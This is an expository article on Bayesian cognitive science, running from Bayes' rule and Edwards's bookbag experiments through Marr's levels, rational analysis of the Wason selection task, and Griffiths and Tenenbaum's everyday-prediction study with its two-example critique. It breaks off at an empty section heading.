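# Bayesian cognitive science: explaining the mind as probabilistic inference about hidden structure

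## Bayes' rule and its history in psychology

Bayesian cognitive science is a research programme in psychology that explains perception, learning and reasoning as probabilistic inference. It starts from the fact that people regularly reach conclusions that their evidence does not settle. A two-year-old who has heard a few horses called "horse" uses the word more or less correctly for others. Yet the same examples fit "animal", "horse, but not Clydesdale" and many stranger groupings. A set of only twenty objects has more than a million subsets, and in principle a new word could name any of them. Children also infer from a handful of cases that one event causes another. Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues (2011) point out in *How to Grow a Mind* that this is too few cases to compute even a reliable correlation.

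Philosophers call this the problem of induction. If the data cannot pick out one conclusion, the learner must also be relying on something other than the data. Bayesians propose that learners bring background knowledge in the form of probabilities, and that Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, describes how they combine it with what they observe.

### The rule and its terms

A latent variable is something the learner cannot observe but can infer from what it observes, such as the disease behind a cough or the goal behind an action. A generative model describes how hidden states of the world produce observations, with a probability for each step. *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2011) uses an example to show that learners need such a model because the same observation can support different conclusions, depending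 on the process that produced it. If 80% of the people around you on a bus are coughing, that suggests a new virus. In a doctor's waiting room, the same amount of coughing suggests very little, because waiting rooms are always full of sick people.

The hypothesis space is the set of possible explanations that the learner can consider. Each hypothesis h has a prior, written P(h), which is the probability the learner gives it before seeing the data d. The likelihood, P(d|h), is the probability of the data if h were true. The posterior, P(h|d), is the probability of h once the learner has taken the data into account. Bayes' rule connects them:

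P(h|d) = P(d|h) × P(h) / Σ P(d|h′) × P(h′)

The denominator sums over every hypothesis h′ in the space, so the posteriors add up to one. When one hypothesis becomes more probable, the others together become less probable by the same amount. The data affect the posterior only through the likelihood. Anything else that leads a learner to prefer one hypothesis over another is an inductive bias, and in a Bayesian model much of this bias is in the prior and the choice of hypothesis space.

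Bayes' rule is uncontroversial as mathematics, since it follows in a line or two from the definition of conditional probability. It becomes a theory of learning only if probabilities stand for degrees of belief, an interpretation that goes back to Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century. The rule then describes how a rational person should change their mind.

Tenenbaum and colleagues illustrate Bayes' rule with a man called John, who is coughing and might have a cold, lung disease or heartburn. They give no numbers, so the ones below are only illustrative.

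| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a cough | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.0800 | 0.93 |
| Lung disease | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.0008 | 0.01 |
| Heartburn | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.06 |

Each posterior is the product in its row divided by the sum of the three products, 0.0858. A cold is the most probable cause because it is common and often comes with a cough. Lung disease is just as likely to produce a cough but is a hundred times rarer, and heartburn is as common as a cold but seldom comes with a cough.

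The priors in the table add up to about 0.2, since most people have none of these conditions. Dividing by the total compares only the three explanations and ignores all others. Perfors and colleagues work through a similar example with priors that add up to one (0.5 for a cold, 0.4 for heartburn and 0.1 for lung cancer) and get a probability of 0.75 for the cold. They concede that a realistic version would include many more diseases, and that a patient can have two at once. The cold is the most probable explanation in both examples, but its exact probability depends heavily on what the modeller puts in.

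Changing the prior or the likelihood shows how the two trade off. If John has smoked heavily for forty years, a prior of 0.03 for lung disease might be more sensible, and the posterior for lung disease rises from 0.01 to 0.22. Coughing up blood might have a likelihood of 0.3 under lung disease, 0.001 under a cold and 0.0001 under heartburn. If John has that symptom, the original priors give lung disease a posterior of 0.73, even though it is so rare.

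### Edwards and the cautious statistician

In the early 1960s, Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, began testing whether people revise their beliefs in this way. The US Air Force funded the work. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) reports his best-known task, which uses bookbags and poker chips. The experimenter picks one of ten bags at random. Some bags hold mostly red chips and the others mostly blue, in proportions the participant knows, for instance 70 to 30. The experimenter then draws twenty chips, one at a time, putting each back before the next draw. After every draw, the participant estimates the probability that the bag holds mostly red chips.

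The correct answer is easy to compute in odds. Posterior odds equal prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Each red chip multiplies the odds on a red bag by 70/30, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. If both kinds of bag were equally likely initially, drawing four more red chips than blue gives odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97.

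Edwards's participants revised their estimates in the right direction but by far too little. When Bayes' rule gave a probability above 0.999, they typically answered between 0.80 and 0.90. Edwards named this conservatism. The errors were regular enough that a simple model fitted most of the answers by raising the correct likelihood ratio to a power below one, as if people thought the bags were closer to half and half than they were. In a follow-up with fifteen students and 70–30 bags, the estimates were roughly those that a perfect Bayesian would give for bags between 55–45 and 57–43. *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 1968) gives the rule of thumb that people need two to five observations to revise their estimates as much as Bayes' rule would after one, which corresponds to a power between 0.5 and 0.2 in the model.

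One possible explanation for the effect was the response scale, because someone who has already answered 0.9 has little room to go higher. Participants who gave odds, which have no upper limit, were less conservative, but they still revised their beliefs much less than Bayes' rule requires. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that the size of the shortfall did not depend on the priors or the amount of data, and that it shrank as each observation became less informative. When the evidence was nearly worthless, people overreacted. Edwards thought that people understand what each chip means but are bad at combining the evidence from several chips. He proposed military systems in which human experts would judge how probable each piece of evidence was under each hypothesis, and a machine would apply Bayes' rule to their judgments.

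These results gave a fairly flattering picture of the mind. In 1967, Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments and concluded that probability theory could serve as the basis for psychological models. They described the mind as an "intuitive statistician" (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021, *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*).

### Base rates

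Amos Tversky had encountered this research as a postdoctoral fellow in Edwards's laboratory. Daniel Kahneman, who invited him to present it at a seminar in Jerusalem, did not believe it. *Subjective Probability* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972) rejected the view that people are approximate Bayesians and argued that they judge how probable something is by its representativeness, meaning how closely it resembles the population or process it came from. Resemblance does not depend on sample size, so sample size should have little effect on the judgments, and Kahneman and Tversky's experiments confirmed this. They found such results discouraging for anyone who wanted to see people as reasonable intuitive statisticians, and wrote that a person evaluating evidence "is not Bayesian at all".

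The best-known evidence came a year later. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told one group of participants that psychologists had written personality sketches of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five sketches and estimated the probability that each described an engineer. The proportions of engineers and lawyers are the base rates, which should act as priors. The experimenters did not need to know how strongly any sketch pointed to engineering, because that strength cancels out when one compares the groups. The odds in the second group should be (7/3)/(3/7), or 5.44, times the odds in the first. If the first group answers 50%, the second should answer about 84%.

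The actual averages were 50% and 55%. People knew how to use a base rate, since they correctly answered 30% and 70% when asked about a man they knew nothing about. But when they read a sketch of a man called Dick, written to reveal nothing about his profession, the median answer was 50% in both groups, so even a useless description was enough to make people ignore the base rate.

In the same paper, graduate students in psychology read about Tom W., an orderly and rather unsociable student, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. Their rankings correlated at 0.97 with another group's judgments of how similar he was to the typical student in each field, and at −0.65 with estimates of how many students each field had. More than 95% thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although humanities and education had an estimated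 three times as many students.

The two bodies of work conflict. Edwards's participants gave new evidence too little weight relative to the prior, and Kahneman and Tversky's gave it too much. Lejarraga and Hertwig trace much of the difference to method. Edwards let people watch evidence accumulate and revise their estimates many times, whereas Kahneman and Tversky gave them a written description and asked for a single answer. Across the 604 experiments they examined, description dominated after 1974. Method is plausibly part of the explanation, but Edwards's own checks count against the simplest version of it. He had compared sequential with non-sequential presentation and found about the same conservatism, and the five students in his simplest bookbag experiment never learned which bag was the right one. Lejarraga and Hertwig also mention random error as a possible explanation. It pulls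 estimates towards the middle of the scale, which can look like conservatism or neglect of base rates, depending on the numbers in the problem.

### The return of the Bayesian approach

The negative verdict held for about fifteen years. Then, in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), Roger Shepard asked how any creature that has learned something about one object should treat a similar one, rather than how well people estimate probabilities.

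A bird eats a berry of a certain size and finds it good. Some range of sizes is edible, but the bird does not know where the range begins or ends. The range is the latent variable, and the hypotheses are all the ranges that include the first berry. A second berry is good if the true range includes it too. If the range has length s and the berries differ in size by x, the chance that it does is 1 − x/s when s is greater than x, and zero otherwise. Averaging this chance over the bird's uncertainty about s gives a curve that falls as x grows. If the bird's beliefs about s follow the distribution λ²s·e^(−λs), the average is exactly e^(−λx), an exponential decline. Shepard showed that quite different assumptions about s lead to nearly the same curve.

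Shepard's law is that the tendency to generalize from one stimulus to another falls off roughly exponentially with the psychological, rather than physical, distance between them. Shepard inferred this distance from the pattern of generalization among many stimuli. Data from both people and pigeons fitted the law. Pigeons do not calculate with stated percentages, so a Bayesian account could evidently succeed without assuming any skill at the explicit probability calculations that Edwards had set his students.

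In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), John Anderson extended the strategy to memory, categorization, causal learning and problem solving. He derived the best solution to the problem that the environment poses and compared behaviour with it. Bayesian research in psychology expanded greatly after 2000, driven by better tools. Statisticians and computer scientists had developed graphical models, which break a large web of uncertain variables into manageable pieces, and sampling methods for estimating posteriors that are too complex to calculate exactly. With these tools, psychologists could work out what a Bayesian learner would conclude about a grammar or a network of causes, whereas earlier studies had used simpler problems, such as deciding which of two kinds of bookbag a sample came from.

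Many psychologists also use Bayesian statistics to analyse their data, which is a separate matter. The prior in data analysis is the researcher's own and concerns, say, the size of an experimental effect, whereas in a Bayesian model of cognition the researcher attributes the prior to the participant. Researchers can adopt either approach without the other. Kahneman and Tversky tested people against Bayes' rule with conventional significance tests, and a researcher can use Bayesian statistics to evaluate a theory on which people are not Bayesian. Edwards championed both approaches. In 1963 he and his colleagues urged experimenters to adopt Bayesian statistics, but according to Lejarraga and Hertwig, practice took nearly four decades to begin to change.

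By 2011 the programme was mature enough for Tenenbaum and colleagues to organize it around three questions: how abstract knowledge guides learning and inference from sparse data, what forms that knowledge takes in different domains and tasks, and how people acquire it. Bayes' rule answers only the first. The other two respond to an older stalemate between those who held that people have richly structured knowledge that must be largely innate and those who held that people learn what they know, but only as a web of associations. Tenenbaum and colleagues wanted an account in which knowledge is both structured and learned. They regarded this possibility as the main reason for the approach's popularity and the main target of its critics.

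They also limited the claim to inferences that the mind is built to perform well because biology has had time and cause to develop efficient mechanisms for them, such as those in perception, language, memory and the control of movement. They expect errors when people work consciously with probabilities as numbers, which is a recent cultural invention that few people master. This explains the engineers and lawyers results reasonably well. The Tom W. results are harder to explain this way, because the students who read about him saw no percentages and only had to rank nine fields, using what they already knew about how many people study each. That task is not obviously explicit arithmetic.

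## Marr's three levels and the method of rational analysis

Shepard's pigeons generalize roughly as a Bayesian would, although they know no probability theory. A researcher can therefore be right about what an animal should conclude from its evidence without knowing how it does so. The British neuroscientist David Marr gave cognitive science its standard way of separating these two questions, and most Bayesian models depend on it.

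### Marr's cash register

Marr (1982) illustrated the idea in *Vision* with a supermarket cash register. The computational level describes what the machine does and why. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits our sense of a fair bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not affect the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund should cost nothing overall.

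These four conditions don't uniquely define addition, although Marr wrote that they define it mathematically. Cubing the prices, summing the cubes and taking the cube root also satisfies all four. Requiring that a one-cent item add one cent to any bill excludes such alternatives. With that condition, the example shows that one can sometimes derive what a machine should compute from the demands of its task, without opening it up.

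The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents the numbers and what procedure it applies to them. The implementation level concerns how the parts physically carry out that procedure. A child adding on paper and the transistors in a cash register may follow the same procedure in very different materials. Marr also gave the example of a tic-tac-toe machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's building set.

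One computational account can fit many algorithms. Take 37 + 25:

- Working in columns from the right, 7 + 5 is 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1. Then 3 + 2 + 1 is 6, which gives 62.
- Counting up from 37 in 25 steps of one also gives 62.
- In Roman numerals, one can pool the symbols of XXXVII and XXV, then exchange five Xs for an L and two Vs for an X. The result is LXII.

The theory of addition is true of all three. To find out which one a person uses, a psychologist would look at timing and mistakes. Someone who counts will slow down as the second number grows and will sometimes be off by one. Someone who works in columns will slow down as the number of digits grows, and might forget to carry and answer 52. Marr used this kind of evidence himself. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm that the brain might use to match the images from the two eyes and judge depth. Perceptual experiments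 convinced them that the brain does not use it, so they proposed another but kept the same computational theory.

Some facts about perception need an explanation at only one level. Afterimages, such as the spot seen after staring at a light bulb, come mainly from the physical workings of the eye. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations, needs an explanation at more than one level. The brain presumably has a circuit with two stable states, but Marr thought few people would accept an explanation that left out the drawing's two equally plausible three-dimensional interpretations.

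Marr thought neuroscientists and AI researchers had neglected the computational level. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Understanding why feathers and wings have the shapes they do requires some knowledge of aerodynamics.

### Does the computational level require optimality?

Marr took some time to settle on three levels. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) lists four, separating mechanisms from the hardware that realizes them, and *Representing visual information* lists two. Every version includes a computational level, but later readers disagree about what belongs in it.

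Bradley Love (2015) argues that the computational level only describes which outputs go with which inputs, and that researchers have "repurposed" it to mean the best possible output for each input, given some assumptions. Shimon Edelman thinks the computational level is about purpose and utility.

*Vision* gives each of them some support. Marr wanted to know the goal of a computation and why it is appropriate, so a bare list of inputs and outputs would not have satisfied him. But he did not insist on optimality, writing that a theory might show a computation to be "optimal in some sense" or guaranteed to work correctly. He also counted Noam Chomsky's grammar as a true computational theory, because it specifies how an English sentence breaks down into parts without saying how anyone finds them. The theory does not have to show that English grammar is the best possible. In another of Marr's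 examples, a housefly wastes energy chasing falling leaves because its visual system is set to intercept nearby flies, and Marr was content to say that the fly can tolerate the waste.

The Bayesian use of the computational level is compatible with Marr's, but it also requires an optimal solution, a requirement that comes largely from Anderson.

### Anderson's six steps

Anderson proposed to predict behaviour from the structure of the environment, where most cognitive psychologists tried to predict it from mental mechanisms. His method, rational analysis, has six steps:

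1. Specify the goals of the cognitive system precisely.
2. Describe mathematically the environment that the system is adapted to.
3. Assume as little as possible about the limits on what the system can compute.
4. Derive the best behaviour, given the goals, the environment and the limits.
5. Check the predictions against the evidence.
6. Repeat, refining the theory.

The last step is ordinary scientific practice, but a theorist who knows the data can keep adjusting the assumed environment until the best behaviour in it matches what people do. A good fit is much more convincing when separate evidence supports the model's description of the environment.

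### Wason's four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in 1966. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces are A, K, 2 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants choose the cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, so the logical choice is A and 7. Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason reported in 1970 that only 4% of participants chose that pair, while 46% chose A and 2 and 33% chose A alone. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that experiments can refute general laws but never confirm them, and by that standard people are very bad at testing hypotheses.

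Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, argued that this was the wrong standard. They assumed that the participant's goal is to reduce uncertainty about which of two hypotheses is true: that the rule holds without exception, or that letters and numbers are unrelated. They modeled the environment as one where the properties named in a rule are usually rare, which they called the rarity assumption. The only limit they assumed was that looking at irrelevant data wastes effort.

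To find the best choice, they measured uncertainty in bits:

uncertainty = −Σ P(h) × log₂ P(h)

The sum runs over the hypotheses. Two equally probable hypotheses give an uncertainty of one bit, and certainty gives zero. Before turning a card, a participant does not know what is on the back, so the value of turning it is an average over the possible results d:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − Σ P(d) × (uncertainty after seeing d)

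Oaksford and Chater's everyday example is the rule that if people eat tripe, they feel sick. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 people in 100 have eaten tripe, and that 9 of the other 90 feel sick for unrelated reasons. All 10 tripe eaters also feel sick if the rule is true, but only one does if tripe has no effect. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half.

Asking a sick person what they have eaten corresponds to turning over the 2. If the rule is true, 10 of the 19 sick people have eaten tripe, compared with 1 in 10 if tripe has no effect. The answer "tripe" would raise the probability of the rule to 0.84, and any other answer would lower it to 0.34. On average, the question removes 0.16 bits of uncertainty.

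Asking a healthy person corresponds to turning over the 7. A healthy tripe eater would refute the rule. But even if tripe has no effect, only 9 of the 90 healthy people have eaten it, so the person asked will very probably have eaten something else. That answer raises the probability of the rule only to 0.53, and the expected information gain is 0.05 bits.

The table compares the expected gains with the average rates at which participants chose each card. Oaksford and Chater collected these rates from 34 versions of the task, in 13 studies with 845 participants. The last column is for a case in which half of all people have eaten tripe and half of the others feel sick.

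| Card | Equivalent person | Participants choosing it | Gain in bits, rare properties | Gain in bits, common properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ate tripe | 89% | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | Feels sick | 62% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 7 | Feels well | 25% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| K | Did not eat tripe | 16% | 0 | 0 |

If the properties are rare, ranking the cards by their gains gives the same order as people's choices. If they are common, however, A and 7 have the highest gains, and these are the cards Popper would choose. The defence of the usual answer therefore depends on the properties being rare. The priors matter much less, because changing them rescales the gains but hardly affects their order.

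The model does not explain why 16% of people turn over the K, which has no value under either assumption. Oaksford and Chater supposed that some participants do not analyse the problem properly. In some later calculations, they applied the sixth step by adding a small constant to the value of every card.

### Testing the rarity assumption

Oaksford and Chater argued that most words name things that are rare in our surroundings. They also pointed out that Anderson's model best fit people's judgments about causes with a prior of 0.25 for a cause and 0.27 for an effect, which suggests that people expect both to be fairly uncommon.

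The cards do not fit this argument well. Five of the 26 letters are vowels, but half of all digits are even. With those proportions, the formula gives about 0.10 bits for the 7 and 0.02 for the 2, so the 7 is the better choice. Oaksford and Chater reply that people bring to the laboratory an expectation formed by a lifetime of ordinary rules. This is plausible, but it means we cannot check the assumption by inspecting the materials.

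Rules containing "not" give a better test. Under the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is not a 2 on the other", the second property is common, since most numbers are not 2. The model now predicts that people will favour the 2, the card that could refute the rule. In the experiments that Oaksford and Chater reviewed, participants chose it about three times as often as the card that fitted the rule. But someone who simply picks the cards the rule mentions would also choose the 2. Jonathan Evans had already proposed this explanation, known as matching bias.

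Later researchers tested the rarity assumption more directly, with mixed results. In 1999 Klaus Oberauer and colleagues varied how common the properties were in three experiments and found that choices followed the model's predictions weakly at best. In 2001 Craig McKenzie and colleagues reported that people tend to phrase "if–then" hypotheses in terms of rare events, as the assumption requires. *Optimal data selection*, a later review by Oaksford and Chater, discusses the apparently contrary experiments and concludes that some version of the model is still the best account of the task. The evidence supports rarity as a reasonable description of everyday hypotheses, but it is less clear that people adjust their choices when the properties are not rare.

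### What a match explains

*Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition* (Chater and Oaksford, 1999) distinguishes mechanistic explanations, which describe a thing's inner causes, from purposive ones, which describe the problem it solves. Biologists use both. The heart's muscles and valves explain how it beats, and the need to pump blood explains why animals have one.

Bayesian models usually explain behaviour by its function. In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) write that when behaviour matches the ideal solution, the match "may be why people act the way that they do". They do not infer that people calculate the ideal solution, which they think is impossible for most realistic problems. For example, people have about a thousand kinds of smell receptor, and exact inference of the odours present from an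 arbitrary pattern of activity across all of them would take far too much computation.

The same holds for the four cards. Oaksford and Chater allow that people might calculate information gain unconsciously, or might have an innate or learned habit that happens to give similar answers. Picking the cards that the rule mentions could be such a habit. In that case, matching bias would describe the procedure, and the rational analysis would explain why it usually serves people well. The more readily people's choices change with relevant details of the task, the more likely they are to be calculating something rather than following a habit.

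This type of explanation has three premises, and a good fit does not establish them by itself.

The best evidence that a theorist has identified the right problem is that behaviour changes when the problem does. In another version of the selection task, the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 21, and most participants correctly check the beer drinker and the 19-year-old. Oaksford and Chater argue that the goal is now to catch offenders, so the value of checking a card depends on the chance of catching one and the drawbacks of looking. Kris Kirby found in 1994 that 71% of participants would also check a four-year-old. This fell to 39% when the instructions warned that they could lose their job for bothering an innocent customer. Participants evidently respond to the benefits and drawbacks of checking, although Oaksford and Chater chose the numerical values for these themselves.

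Measurements of the environment can also support the premise. Anderson explained forgetting by proposing that memory keeps information available in proportion to the chance that a person will need it again. He and Lael Schooler then found that words recurred in *New York Times* headlines in a pattern resembling the one his model had assumed. The selection task lacks a comparably direct count of how rare the properties in everyday rules are.

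**The solution is optimal for that problem.** Mathematics can settle this once the assumptions are fixed, but people can dispute the assumptions. Evans and David Over objected that Oaksford and Chater had chosen the wrong measure. One difficulty with it is that evidence can increase uncertainty. Someone who goes from 90% to 50% sure of a rule has learned something, yet by this measure they have lost information. Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. In *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater rejected Laming's analysis and told Evans and Over that an equivalent measure avoids the problem. One such measure is how far the evidence shifts the probabilities. This is never negative, and its average over the possible results equals the expected information gain, so the ranking of the cards does not change.

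The choice of rival hypothesis seems a more serious matter. Oaksford and Chater compared a rule without exceptions with complete independence because that was the simplest alternative. People might have other alternatives in mind, such as a rule that usually holds, and the cards might then have different values.

Rational analysis assumes that some process favours good solutions, because otherwise a match between behaviour and the ideal would be a coincidence. The process could be natural selection or learning, and the method does not depend on which. Chater and Oaksford support the assumption mainly by pointing to how well people cope with very hard problems in perception, movement, language and everyday reasoning, which would be surprising if the mind were an arbitrary collection of mechanisms. This is good evidence about abilities that people use constantly. It is weaker evidence about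 an unfamiliar card puzzle, where participants get no feedback and lose nothing by being wrong, unless the puzzle draws on habits from ordinary inquiry.

A process that reliably finds good solutions may not find the best one, or even one that resembles it. Chater and Oaksford give the example of a salesman who wants the shortest route through a set of towns. Often many routes are almost as short as the best one, and they can visit the towns in completely different orders. For such a problem, the best solution would be a poor guide to what a well-adapted person does. Critics go further and say that optimality explains little even when the best solution matches what people do.

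### From the world's statistics to the learner's model

Oaksford and Chater needed the rarity assumption to hold both for participants' expectations and for the world. Their model predicts people's choices only if people expect the properties in a rule to be rare, and those choices are well adapted to the environment only if the properties really are rare.

An inference can be sensible given a person's beliefs and still be wrong, especially when that person is still learning. Tenenbaum and colleagues mention that young children at first assume each object belongs to only one of the categories they can name. They discover only later that categories form a hierarchy, in which the same object is a Clydesdale, a horse and an animal. A child who has not yet discovered this might reasonably conclude that something called a horse cannot also be an animal, even though English speakers use both words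 for it.

According to the same 2011 review, many early Bayesian models described thinking as approximately optimal inference in a given environment but did not specify how people carry it out. In their own models of learning and development, Tenenbaum and colleagues replaced the objective, fixed statistics of the world with the learner's subjective, growing model of it. The learner's inferences are still approximately optimal relative to that model.

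They placed this view between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels, where other researchers have since added more levels. The view does not fit entirely within either level as Marr defined them. He assigned the choice of representation to the algorithmic level, and a model in which a child represents categories as a tree includes that choice. But the model does not specify the procedure the child uses to compute a posterior from examples.

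If people reason from their own model of the world, rather than being adapted to its actual statistics, researchers can explain systematic mistakes, and how they disappear as the model improves, while still holding that people reason well from what they believe. But the premise about the problem becomes harder to check. Researchers can measure the world's statistics directly, whereas to find out what people believe they need evidence beyond the behaviour that the model is supposed to explain.

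## Where prior beliefs come from and how they are measured

A Bayesian model needs priors before it can make predictions, and researchers can supply them in three ways. They can measure the environment and assume that people's expectations match it, as Anderson and Schooler did when they counted how often words recurred in headlines. They can propose a prior and test its new predictions, as later researchers did with Oaksford and Chater's rarity assumption. Or they can use people's answers to infer the prior that would have produced them.

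Measuring the environment gives the modeller the least freedom, because the figures do not depend on how participants behave. It also requires the strongest assumption, that people's expectations match what actually happens. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) tested this assumption in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, using quantities such as life spans and baking times. They used the other two methods where the assumption failed or where they had no reliable figures.

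### Predicting a total from one observation

Suppose you hear that a movie has earned $40 million so far, and you have to guess its final total. The amount so far, t, is observed, and the final total, T, is the latent variable. Each possible value of T is a hypothesis.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum assume that you are equally likely to hear about the movie at any point between zero and its total. The likelihood of t is therefore 1/T if T is at least t, and zero if T is smaller. This favours smaller totals. A movie that ends up with $50 million is ten times as likely to be at about $40 million when you hear of it as one that ends up with $500 million. Bayes' rule then gives

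P(T|t) ∝ P(T) × 1/T, for T ≥ t

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The model predicts the median of this posterior, which is the value that the true total has an even chance of exceeding.

Movie grosses roughly follow a power law, P(T) ∝ T^(−γ), in which most movies make little and a few make fortunes. The posterior is then proportional to T^(−γ−1), and the probability that the total exceeds some value M is

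P(T > M | t) = (t/M)^γ

Setting this to one half and solving for M gives a prediction of t × 2^(1/γ), so the best guess is always the same multiple of the amount seen so far. For the power law that best fits real movies, γ is about 1.7 and the multiple is about 1.5.

Multiplying by 1.5 would be absurd for life spans, because it implies that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather at 112. Life spans roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16, if one ignores infant deaths. The median life span given a person's current age has no simple formula, but a computer can find it numerically. It stays near the mean for young people and is only slightly above the current age for very old ones.

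The lengths of pharaohs' reigns approximately follow an Erlang distribution, P(T) ∝ T × e^(−T/β), which rises to a peak and then falls off exponentially. Multiplying by 1/T cancels the T and leaves an exponential curve, which has the same shape from any starting point. The model therefore predicts another β × ln 2 years, however long the pharaoh has already ruled.

| Prior | Example | Prediction | Observed so far | Predicted total |
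|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, γ ≈ 1.7 | Movie gross | t × 2^(1/γ) | $40 million | $60 million |
| Erlang, β = 9.34 | Pharaoh's reign | t + β × ln 2 | 11 years | 17.5 years |
| Bell curve, mean 75 | Life span | Found numerically | 18 years | 71 years |
| Bell curve, mean 75 | Life span | Found numerically | 96 years | 101 years |

The likelihood affects these predictions too. Someone who knew only that a man had reached 18 might rule out shorter lives and otherwise leave the prior unchanged, which gives a prediction of 75 instead of 71. The same change in likelihood would raise the prediction for the $40 million movie from $60 million to more than $100 million. A good fit therefore supports the prior and the likelihood together, and a different pair could produce the same predictions.

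### What people predicted

Griffiths and Tenenbaum surveyed two groups of undergraduates, and both groups predicted the lengths of marriages. The first group, of 208 students, also predicted movie grosses, poem lengths, life spans and the reigns of pharaohs. The second, of 142, also predicted movie run times, the terms of US representatives, baking times for cakes and waiting times on the phone to a box office. Each student answered one question about each quantity, using one of five values of t. For example, a student was told that a friend's favourite line of poetry was line 5 of a poem, and guessed the poem's length. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked the students for their intuitions and told them not to make complicated calculations.

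To find the true distributions, the researchers collected data from websites, including figures for 5,302 movies, 1,000 poems, 619 cakes and 126 pharaohs. They then compared the model's predictions with the median answer to each question. Each median was based on usable answers from roughly 25 to 40 students.

For life spans, run times, movie grosses, poem lengths and representatives' terms, the students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the optimal ones, although Griffiths and Tenenbaum had adjusted nothing to fit them. The students were also close for baking times, which have an irregular distribution that matches none of the three formulas. They were clearly not applying one rule to everything. A standard prior for someone who knows nothing about a quantity is 1/T, a power law with γ = 1. Under this prior, the prediction is always double the observed value, so a 75-year-old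 would be expected to live to 150.

The students overestimated how long pharaohs reigned. To find out why, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other undergraduates how long a pharaoh typically ruled. The median answer was 30 years, but the Erlang distribution fitted to the real reigns has a median of about 16. Raising the median to 30 changes the distribution's β from 9.34 to 17.9, and the model then predicts a total reign of about 23 years for a pharaoh who has ruled for 11. With this prior, the model's predictions closely matched the original answers. The students seem to have known the shape of the distribution but not its scale. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that they started from modern monarchs and did not adjust enough for shorter lives in ancient Egypt, which is plausible but untested.

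Two other quantities could not serve as tests of the model. For marriages, 52% of students answered that the marriage would last forever, so there was no usable median. For waiting times, experts disagreed about the true distribution. Griffiths and Tenenbaum instead looked for the prior that best fitted the answers, which was a power law with a γ of 2.43. It predicts a total wait of 4 minutes for someone who has already been on hold for 3 minutes. Because they chose this prior to fit the answers, the fit does not show whether people predict waiting times well.

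Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that everyday judgments are much closer to optimal inference than earlier research had suggested. Unlike the students who read about Tom W., these students used what they already knew about how common different outcomes are. One possible reason is that the questions contained only a number and a little context, with no personality sketch to compare with a stereotype.

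### Could two remembered cases be enough?

A crowd can be accurate even when most of its members are not. In 1906, visitors to an English livestock show guessed the weight of an ox, and their average guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound below its actual weight. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in a critique that shares its main title, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, with the original study, argued that the same effect could explain the students' success. Each student had given only one answer per quantity, so the match with the Bayesian model appeared only in the medians.

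Mozer and colleagues simulated people who know very little. Each person remembers only k examples, picked at random from the true distribution. To predict a total from the amount observed so far, t, the person discards any examples smaller than t and guesses the smallest one left. Someone who remembers poems of 5 and 12 lines, and hears line 7 of another, will guess 12 lines. If no example is large enough, the person guesses 30% more than t.

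They ran the experiment a hundred times with as many simulated people as there had been students. With only two examples per person, the simulated medians were closer to the students' answers than the Bayesian predictions were for six of the eight quantities. For baking times, the error was less than half as large. For movie run times, neither model predicted the students' medians better than a constant equal to their average. The students' medians were also at least as variable as the simulated ones, so one cannot reject the two-example model for making people disagree too much.

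The procedure works partly because picking the smallest remaining example favours small totals, as the factor 1/T does in the Bayesian model. For the same reason, its predictions eventually get worse as a person remembers more examples, and someone who remembered every poem ever written would always guess that a poem was about to end.

The two-example model failed badly on life spans. Hardly any simulated person remembers someone who lived past 96, so the model added 30% and predicted that a 96-year-old would live to 125. Mozer and colleagues fixed this by adding only 3% for life spans. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, object that knowing which percentage suits which quantity is the kind of knowledge the model was supposed to do without.

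Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian might call the two-example model an algorithm that approximates the computational-level solution. They say they would not have considered a model needing twenty examples a qualitatively different account, but they think two examples are too few to credit anyone with knowledge of a whole distribution.

### Working backwards from answers

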